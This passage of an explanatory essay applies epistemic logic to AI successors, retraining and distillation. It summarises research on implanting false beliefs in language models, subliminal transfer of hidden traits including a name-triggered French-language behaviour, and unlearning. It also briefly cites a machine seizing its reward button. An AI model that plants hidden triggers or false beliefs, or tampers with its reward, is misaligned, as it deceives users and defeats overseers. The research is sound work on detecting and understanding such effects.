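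A little noise in f can remove knowledge while changing probabilities only slightly. Suppose f passes on the parity but randomly reverses it 1% of the time. The successor no longer knows the parity, because it always considers a reversal possible. But it still gives the parity it received a probability of 0.99, so for most practical purposes it has lost little.

If f instead leaves the parity blank in 1% of cases, the successor knows the parity in the other 99%, because any parity it receives is correct. Both kinds of noise occur equally often, but only errors that the successor cannot detect keep it from ever knowing the parity.

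### Chains of successors

In a chain of successors, each inheritance function is applied to the output of the previous one. If a function merges two states, no later function can separate them without new input. The two-bit predecessor has four reachable last states, and every handover that loses information reduces the number of reachable states by at least one. So at most three handovers in its chain can lose information, and if three do, the latest successor knows nothing about the bits.

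Two handover functions that each lose no information when applied alone can lose information when applied in sequence. Suppose the predecessor stores two bits, x and y, and their parity. Dropping either y or the parity loses nothing, because the remaining two values determine it. But if the first handover drops y and the second drops the parity, the last successor knows only x. Whether a function loses information depends on the states that can reach it, so testing each function on the original predecessor's states is not enough.

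Random errors also accumulate. If each handover independently reverses the parity with probability ε, the parity is correct after n handovers with probability (1 + (1 − 2ε)ⁿ)/2. For ε = 0.01, this is about 91% after ten handovers and about 57% after a hundred.

One generally can't reconstruct what a predecessor knew from what a later successor knows. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out that there are far more ways to become less informed than to become more informed. A public announcement turns a given model of what agents know into exactly one new model, but many different models could have led to the same result. If a successor knows only the parity of two bits, we therefore can't tell whether its predecessor knew both bits or only their parity.

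### Records and handover messages

A predecessor can leave a record outside itself, such as a note that the successor reads when it starts. All run-based knowledge then survives exactly when no two distinct reachable states lead to both the same inherited state and the same note. A successor that inherits the parity of x and y needs only one more bit, so the note can give either x or y, but repeating the parity would restore no knowledge.

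*Learning What Others Know* (Baltag and Smets, 2021) models an agent that reads another agent's entire database and then knows everything the other agent knew. A file or website can also be an abstract agent, whose information is exactly what it stores. The paper models access to the whole database instead of a list of sentences because expressing everything an agent knows may take a huge formula, and in some cases no formula can express it.

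Some sentences, such as the Moore sentence "x = 1 and my successor does not know it", are true when the predecessor writes them but become false when the successor reads them. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (2025) warns that sharing as much as possible can be a bad strategy when agents want to learn a statement that includes a claim about someone's ignorance.

What the successor learns from a note depends on what it knows about how the predecessor wrote it. Suppose the note contains only the digit 1, and the successor does not know whether this is the value of bit x or bit y. If it has inherited the information that the bits differ, it learns nothing from the note about which bit is 1. If it has inherited the information that they are equal, it knows that both are 1.

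To know p from a note that contains p, the successor must also be able to rule out mistakes, lies and tampering. That is, p must be true in every run where the successor starts from the same inherited state and reads the same note. If p is false in even one such run because the predecessor lied or someone altered the note, the successor does not know p from the note. Dynamic epistemic logic often avoids this issue by assuming that agents accept what they hear. *An Abstract Formal Basis for Digital Crowds* (2014) drops this assumption and allows that an agent might not accept a message it receives, and that the sender might not believe what it sent. If the note has a date, the successor must rule out the same problems for the date, including an error in the predecessor's clock.

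A successor with some doubt about its predecessor can still use the note to update its probabilities. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, represent an agent that does not completely trust a signal as a Bayesian who is unsure what process produced it. This agent's update can depend on how rare the signal is, whereas the update of an agent with complete trust depends only on the ratio of the signal's likelihoods.

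For example, suppose the bits are equally likely to be equal or different, and an honest predecessor is ten times as likely to write a certain note if they differ. A successor that reads this note and trusts it completely gives "different" a probability of 10/11, or about 0.91. Now suppose the successor thinks there is a 10% chance that the note came from a process that ignores the bits and produces this note 10% of the time. If an honest predecessor always writes the note when the bits differ and writes it 10% of the time when they are equal, the successor's probability is still about 0.90. If the honest rates are 1% and 0.1%, it drops to about 0.64, because an honest predecessor rarely writes the note, so it is more likely to have come from the other process.

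### Trusting a successor's reasoning

Researchers in *agent foundations*, the theory of idealized agents, have another reason to worry about successors. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) ask how an agent can approve the construction of a highly similar agent, which may then build another, like tiles repeating across a floor. Their agents rely on formal proof, so a predecessor wants to prove that whatever its successor proves is true.

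Löb's theorem prevents an agent from proving in general that a successor with the same axioms will be right. If a sufficiently strong formal system proves "if p is provable in this system, then p is true", it already proves p. So an agent that could prove this about its own system for every p could also prove every falsehood. This *Löbian obstacle* remains even if the successor inherits all of the predecessor's memory.

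In the logic of runs, by contrast, the truth property guarantees that anything the successor later knows will be true, so nobody has to prove that the successor reasons soundly. The language of K and time has no sentences that can refer to themselves. Löb's theorem becomes a problem for this kind of logic if such sentences are added, and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that S5 and other standard logics of knowledge and belief then become inconsistent.

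Giving each successor a weaker proof system avoids the obstacle, but a long chain may then end with very weak agents. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions in which every agent in an infinite sequence can justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. Researchers studying self-improving AI systems still commonly cite the obstacle. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from it that a system cannot fully certify a structural successor, and proposes approximate trust over a limited period instead.

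A successor may be more capable than its predecessor. Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, argue that an agent must then reason about its successor abstractly, because if it could predict the successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart as its successor. A predecessor that knows the inheritance function f can still work out exactly which run-based statements its successor will know at the start, if there is no new input.

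More recent work uses probability instead of proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that an agent trusts a later agent if it would not prefer to modify that later agent. An agent that follows *updateless decision theory* chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations. They prove, under certain assumptions, that such agents do not strictly prefer to modify themselves.

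Demski and colleagues treat memory as part of what an agent observes, so their theorems do not require agents to keep their memories. But losing memory can make coordination harder. In one of their examples, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which, and has to choose again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and nothing otherwise. Under a simple version of the theory, the agent may choose red if it expects to choose red the other time. It chooses green both times under a version in which it selects the whole plan at once.

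### Knowing what a predecessor valued

Suppose a predecessor wanted a lamp to stay on and recorded this in a note that its successor has every reason to trust. "The predecessor wanted the lamp to stay on" is a run-based statement, so the successor can know it and keep knowing it. But the successor may still want the lamp off, and may use this knowledge to hide the switch from anyone who wants the lamp on.

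An agent's actions depend on its rule for choosing them as well as on what it knows, so two successors can have the same information about their predecessor's wishes while only one of them acts on those wishes. The laws that link K_P and K_S therefore don't guarantee that a successor will share its predecessor's values. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff make similar goals a separate requirement for a tiling agent's offspring.

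*Embedded Agency* (2019) separates the problem of trusting a future self from *value loading*, the problem of giving a newly built agent the right values. In one example, programmers reward a machine by pressing a button whenever it does something they like. The machine could work out what they want, but it can get more reward by taking control of the button. Telling it more about the programmers' wishes would not remove this incentive.

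Even knowledge of values can be difficult to pass on. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent may not fully understand its own goals or be able to write them down exactly. In that case, even a perfectly reliable note describes only part of what the predecessor wanted. A successor can also share its predecessor's values without knowing that it does. If it inherits the rule for choosing actions but no record of where the rule came from, it may act just as the predecessor would have wanted without knowing what the predecessor wanted.

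## Retraining and distillation

A language model is a neural network that continues a text. Its *weights*, usually billions of numbers, determine how likely it is to choose each next *token* (a word or part of a word). Developers set the weights by training the model on large amounts of text. They can later change the weights by *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. In *distillation*, they train a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Whether knowledge lasts through these changes depends first on what the analyst counts as the model's local state.

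### Choosing the local state

A model's information can be in its weights, in its *context* (the text it is currently processing, such as the conversation so far), or in an external memory such as a database. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts agent memory similarly, into weights, internal activations, and discrete items such as stored text. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes a model by itself as a stateless engine that maps prompts to responses, and an agent as a system that runs such a model in a loop and accumulates state.

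If one step is one token and the weights stay fixed, the choice has these consequences:

| Local state | Perfect recall | Synchrony |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Yes | No |
| Weights and context, within one conversation | Yes | Yes |
| Weights and context, over several conversations | No | No |
| Weights, context, and a store that keeps every token in order | Yes | Yes |
| Weights, context, and a store that merges or discards entries | Usually no | Only with a clock |

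The weights alone trivially have perfect recall, because they never change. They may encode that the last date in the training data has passed, but not how long ago.

Within one conversation, the context is like the full log of the lamp, since every step adds a token and nothing disappears. If the conversation grows too long and the oldest text drops out, the agent remembers only its latest observations. When a new conversation begins with an empty context, the agent returns to an earlier state.

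An external store can prevent this, depending on how it handles old entries. Hu and colleagues describe a step that integrates new entries into the existing memory and may combine entries or discard those of little use. Combining or discarding entries can merge states that used to differ. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, proposes a store that only adds entries and records both when a fact was true and when the system stored it. A correction leaves the old entry in place, so the agent can still tell what it had on record before.

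A model usually works with only the few entries that a search of the store returns. If the local state includes the whole store, the agent knows everything the store determines, even if the search never returns the relevant entries. If the local state includes only the retrieved entries, the agent can lose knowledge at one step and regain it at the next.

### Restoring a saved copy

Developers save copies of a model's weights during training and sometimes restore one. Suppose the weights are the local state of the agent in the two-bit example. They are blank at time 0 and store both bits at time 1, and at time 2 engineers restore the copy from time 0. In run r10 the agent's states are then blank, 10, blank.

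This breaks perfect recall, because an agent with perfect recall never returns to a state it has left. It also breaks synchrony, because the agent is in the same state at times 0 and 2. KT1 fails for the proposition x = 1, which the agent knows at time 1 but not at time 2.

Since knowledge depends only on the local state, the restored agent knows exactly what it knew when the engineers saved the copy. For the same reason, at time 0 it could not rule out that it had already read the bits and been restored, so it never knew that it had not yet read them.

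If the engineers restore the copy only when x = 1, the agent with blank weights is in Sleeping Beauty's position. It considers three points possible: time 0 with x = 0, time 0 with x = 1, and time 2 with x = 1. It assigns x = 1 a probability of 1/2 on the Halpern–Tuttle approach and 2/3 on the Elga approach.

All of this assumes that restoration returns the agent's whole local state to an earlier one. If the agent has a log that survives and records the restoration, the agent enters a local state it has never been in before. It still knows whatever the log determines, including the time if the log is dated, but it can forget anything that was only in the weights.

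### What retraining does to the state

Retraining replaces the old weights with new ones that depend on both the old weights and the training data. It can lose and add information in the same step.

Retraining loses information if it merges states, for example if training on unrelated text makes the weights for the readings 10 and 11 the same. It adds information if the new weights depend on facts that the old ones did not, such as the value of a third bit, z, which the training data include correctly in every run.

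Taken literally, the condition for merging is very strict. If developers train two different sets of weights on the same data in the same order, the results will normally still differ in some decimal place. If that decimal place determines y, the agent still knows y by the definition, even if nobody could get the model to state it. The same problem arose with the 600-digit number and its factors.

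An analyst can define a model's local state as its behaviour, meaning the probabilities it gives to every possible answer to every possible prompt. Different weights that produce the same behaviour then count as the same state, and a model has forgotten y if its behaviour no longer depends on y. This definition covers all possible prompts, but a test can try only some of them.

### Measuring what fine-tuning removes

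No benchmark measures knowledge in the logic's sense. To know p, a model must be in a state that occurs only where p is true, and a correct answer in one actual case cannot establish that. Comparing two models shows somewhat more, because if they reliably give different answers to the same prompt, their states differ. But their states may differ even when their answers match, so tests can show that a model has kept a distinction but not that it has lost one.

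Even with that caution, the losses from fine-tuning are informative. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways of teaching a model a new task. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce answers it is given. In *reinforcement learning*, it produces its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. The researchers trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They then tested each model on unrelated skills it had before this training.

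Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could reach the same score on the new task, but supervised fine-tuning reduced performance on earlier tasks much more. In mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on earlier tasks, while scores on those tasks hardly changed with reinforcement learning.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from the original ones, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models.

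Reinforcement learning keeps the model closer to the original because it trains on answers the model already tends to give. Reinforcement learning is not essential for limiting forgetting, since supervised fine-tuning caused even less in the image experiment when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the original model's outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues note that they tested only models of moderate size and do not know why larger shifts disrupt earlier abilities.

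These results bear on perfect recall, but a lower score could mean either that training merged states or that the model no longer uses information its weights still contain. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, separated the two possibilities with an experiment on *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove an ability:

1. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, and a second model of the same design on English alone.
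2. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on both languages, until the difference between their outputs was close to zero.
3. They then trained both models on Korean.

The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster. The same happened in an arithmetic version, where multiplication and division were the abilities to remove. So two models can behave almost identically while their weights differ in a way that affects what they do after further training. An analyst who took behaviour as the local state would have concluded that the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. Relearning speed is also a measure of behaviour, but it reveals a difference that did not show up on ordinary test questions.

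### False beliefs

Retraining can also make a model confident of something false. Suppose that at time 2, whatever the value of y, engineers fine-tune the agent on documents stating that y = 0, and that the agent keeps x. It ends up in the same state in r10 and r11 and asserts that y = 0 in both. We cannot use the operator K to describe this as a false belief, because by the truth property an agent can know only what is true. We can use K only to express that the agent does not know y in either run.

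Describing the error requires another operator, B, for belief. One definition assigns each local state a non-empty set of *plausible* points, chosen from the points where the agent has that state. The agent believes p if p is true at all of them. In the example, only the point in r10 is plausible, so in r11 the agent falsely believes that y = 0.

Most of the laws for a single moment still hold when B replaces K:

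| Law | For belief |
|---|---|
| Closure under consequence | Holds |
| Truth | Fails |
| Positive and negative introspection | Hold |
| The agent never believes both p and not p | Holds |
| KT1, with perfect recall | Can fail |
| KT2, with perfect recall and synchrony | Can fail |

The introspection laws hold because the agent has the same local state, and so the same beliefs, at every plausible point. For the same reason, the agent always believes that its present beliefs are true. It need not believe that its later beliefs will be true. For example, an agent that knows y = 1 may also know that engineers are about to make it believe that y = 0.

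KT1 and KT2 can fail even for an agent with perfect recall and a clock. Suppose the agent has not yet read y but believes that it is 0 and always will be. One step later it reads y = 1 and drops that belief, though it has forgotten nothing.

KT1 would hold for belief if every run that is plausible later had also been plausible earlier, which is essentially Witzel's condition on histories. But then an agent that wrongly believed y = 0 would have to keep believing it, even after seeing that y = 1. Persistence is desirable for knowledge because knowledge is always true. An agent that can recover from false beliefs must be able to violate KT1 for belief.

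Under this definition, an agent believes whatever it knows. If it has perfect recall and knows a stable fact, it will always know it and so can never come to believe the opposite. Engineers can therefore install a false belief about such a fact only if the agent first loses its knowledge of it.

This creates a difficulty if the local state is the exact weights. The retrained weights may still determine that y = 1, and the agent would then still know and believe that y = 1 while asserting that y = 0. The analyst can choose a coarser local state, or allow plausible points where the agent has a different local state. The introspection laws may fail under the second option, since the agent can have different beliefs at those points.

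Experiments suggest that the false beliefs researchers install in language models vary in depth. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make a 70-billion-parameter language model believe 24 false claims, one at a time. For each claim, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 artificial documents written as if the claim were true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

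The fine-tuned models used most of these claims in tasks that did not mention them, such as writing code for a smart oven. They usually maintained the claims when told that they had just been fine-tuned on something false, and during a four-turn debate with another model. A model that was only given a claim in its instructions also used it in such tasks, but often gave it up when challenged.

Trained beliefs that contradicted basic science were more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. If the local state is the weights alone, no single set of beliefs fits both responses. If it also includes the context, the model's state differs between the two cases, so its beliefs can differ too.

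Researchers can also put the false claim in the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a marked part of the prompt. They then put new false facts in that part. They counted an answer as showing belief if it relied on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. The share of such answers rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

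These beliefs were less resistant to challenge than beliefs trained into the weights one at a time. Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean that the model behaves as if the fact were true, and they stress that behaviour alone cannot prove belief. They therefore looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in a readout of the model's internal activations, and found little sign of them for the installed facts. When they rewarded the model for not citing the prompt, the belief rate rose further but became harder to trust, because they had trained the model on nearly the same thing they were measuring.

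### When the analyst leaves retraining out

An agent may not know what it has read if engineers can alter its memory, just as the receiver would not know the sender's bit if the line could flip it. In the two-bit example, suppose engineers can write "10" into the agent's memory whatever the bits are. The system must then include a run in which both bits are 1 but the agent's state at time 1 is still (1, 10). The agent then does not know that y = 0 even in r10, where it read the bits correctly and nobody interfered.

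The agent never knew that y would always be 0, so it has not lost any knowledge in this case. An analyst who left out the extra run was wrong to ascribe that knowledge to it. KT1 has not failed either, because here it applies only if the agent knows that y will always be 0.

If retraining can happen only at time 2 and the agent has a clock, the analyst was right that the agent knew y at time 1, but wrong to conclude that the agent would still know it later, or that the agent knew it would. If the agent has no clock and may return to an earlier state, even a future event can affect what it knows now, as with the saved copy.

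Adding runs to a system can remove an agent's knowledge of plain facts but can't create it, because it can only add points to the agent's information sets. An analysis of what a trained model knows should therefore include every training history that could have produced the model's present state. If one of these histories would instil the belief that p even when p is false, the model doesn't know p, however reliably it answers. Few histories may fit if the local state is the model's exact weights, but if it is the model's behaviour, there may be many, including some in which someone implanted a false belief.

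### Distillation as limited observation

Distillation trains a student on the teacher's outputs for a sample of inputs, without access to the teacher's weights. If two states of the teacher would produce the same outputs on all of those inputs, a student with the same starting state and training procedure ends up in the same state either way. Distillation therefore gives an inheritance function that merges any teacher states whose outputs match on the sample.

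What a student can learn from a teacher's outputs also depends on what the student already knows. If the teacher knows two bits, x and y, and the developers ask it only for x, a student that already knows the parity of the two bits can work out y as well.

The teacher's outputs can reveal y without being about y. Suppose that in every run the teacher answers any request for a random number with an even number if y = 0 and an odd number if y = 1. Then a student that retains the number knows y.

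In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a similar effect in trained models, which they called *subliminal learning*. In a typical experiment, they told a teacher model that it loved owls or cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only the numbers and fine-tuned a student model on them. The student often came to name the same animal as its favourite.

According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model, although a broad enough set of questions can carry a trait to a different model. Training a student from a different model on the same numbers usually does not change its behaviour in the same way.

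*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a finding that the effect depends on the few places in the data where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of the training mostly removes the effect. The account of distillation as observation would predict this, since those tokens distinguish one possible teacher from another.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student could learn to do something its original model could not do at all. They randomly generated a small neural network and trained a teacher to predict its outputs from 50,000 examples. The teacher then answered ordinary instructions and continued lists of words. After removing digits and words connected with the task, they trained a student on about 260,000 of these responses.

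They compared two ways of showing the student the same teacher. One student saw the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 likely tokens at each position, and the other saw only the token the teacher actually produced:

| Predictor | R² on new inputs |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.92 |
| Student trained on probabilities | 0.38 |
| Best linear formula | 0.27 |
| Student trained on tokens | 0.00 |

The linear formula had access to the training examples, which the students never saw. Because the network was random, the first student could only have got its partial ability from the teacher. The second student did inherit the answer format. All of its answers were four whole numbers, compared with 0.1% before training. A sampled token carries much less information about the teacher than the probabilities it came from.

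Training on a teacher's tokens was enough to improve an ability the student already had in a weaker form. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%, so the improvement must have come from the teacher's letter-counting training. When they trained only one type of component in both models, the student reached 59.8%.

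They also gave a teacher the habit of answering in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names, and never for prompts with men's names or no names. A tester who used no women's names would have found nothing unusual.

The transfer is fragile, though. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it disappears when developers adjust all of the student's weights. It appeared only with LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The transfer also depended on the context. After one such fine-tuning, a student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt began with the same standard sentence as in training, but in only 12.9% without it. The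 rate before fine-tuning was 8.9%.

Dubiński and colleagues later found that more complex abilities can transfer, but they also trained all their students with LoRA. Their results therefore do not show that these abilities would transfer when developers adjust all the weights. The wolf result is another reason the context may belong in the local state, since the same weights behaved very differently after different opening sentences.

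A student's new behaviour is not always a reliable guide to its teacher. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied 30 favourite colours and found that a student can shift more strongly towards a related colour than towards the teacher's own, in which case an observer who inferred the teacher's favourite from the student's would be wrong.

Distillation can also fail to transfer abilities. Lee and colleagues took models that had unlearned Korean, or multiplication and division, and distilled each into a randomly initialized student. The students kept the abilities the researchers wanted to preserve, but relearned the removed ones much more slowly than their teachers did, in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never seen the unwanted material. The teachers' weights still held something that helped with relearning, but training on their outputs transferred little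 of it to the students.

This is compatible with subliminal learning, in which a student that shares the teacher's original weights can pick up traits from apparently unrelated outputs. Students in the other set of experiments started with random weights, so they had neither this shared background nor any trace of the removed ability.

Lee and colleagues also tried starting points in between, mixing random noise into the weights of the unlearned model and then training this damaged copy to imitate the undamaged one. More noise made the removed ability harder to bring back, but the copy also needed more training to recover its other abilities. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, and producing it took 60–80% of the computation. On a larger existing model with 2 billion parameters, the advantage over other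 methods was less clear, and scores on a general knowledge test fell by nearly 5%. Lee and colleagues suspect they gave this model too little training to repair the damage.
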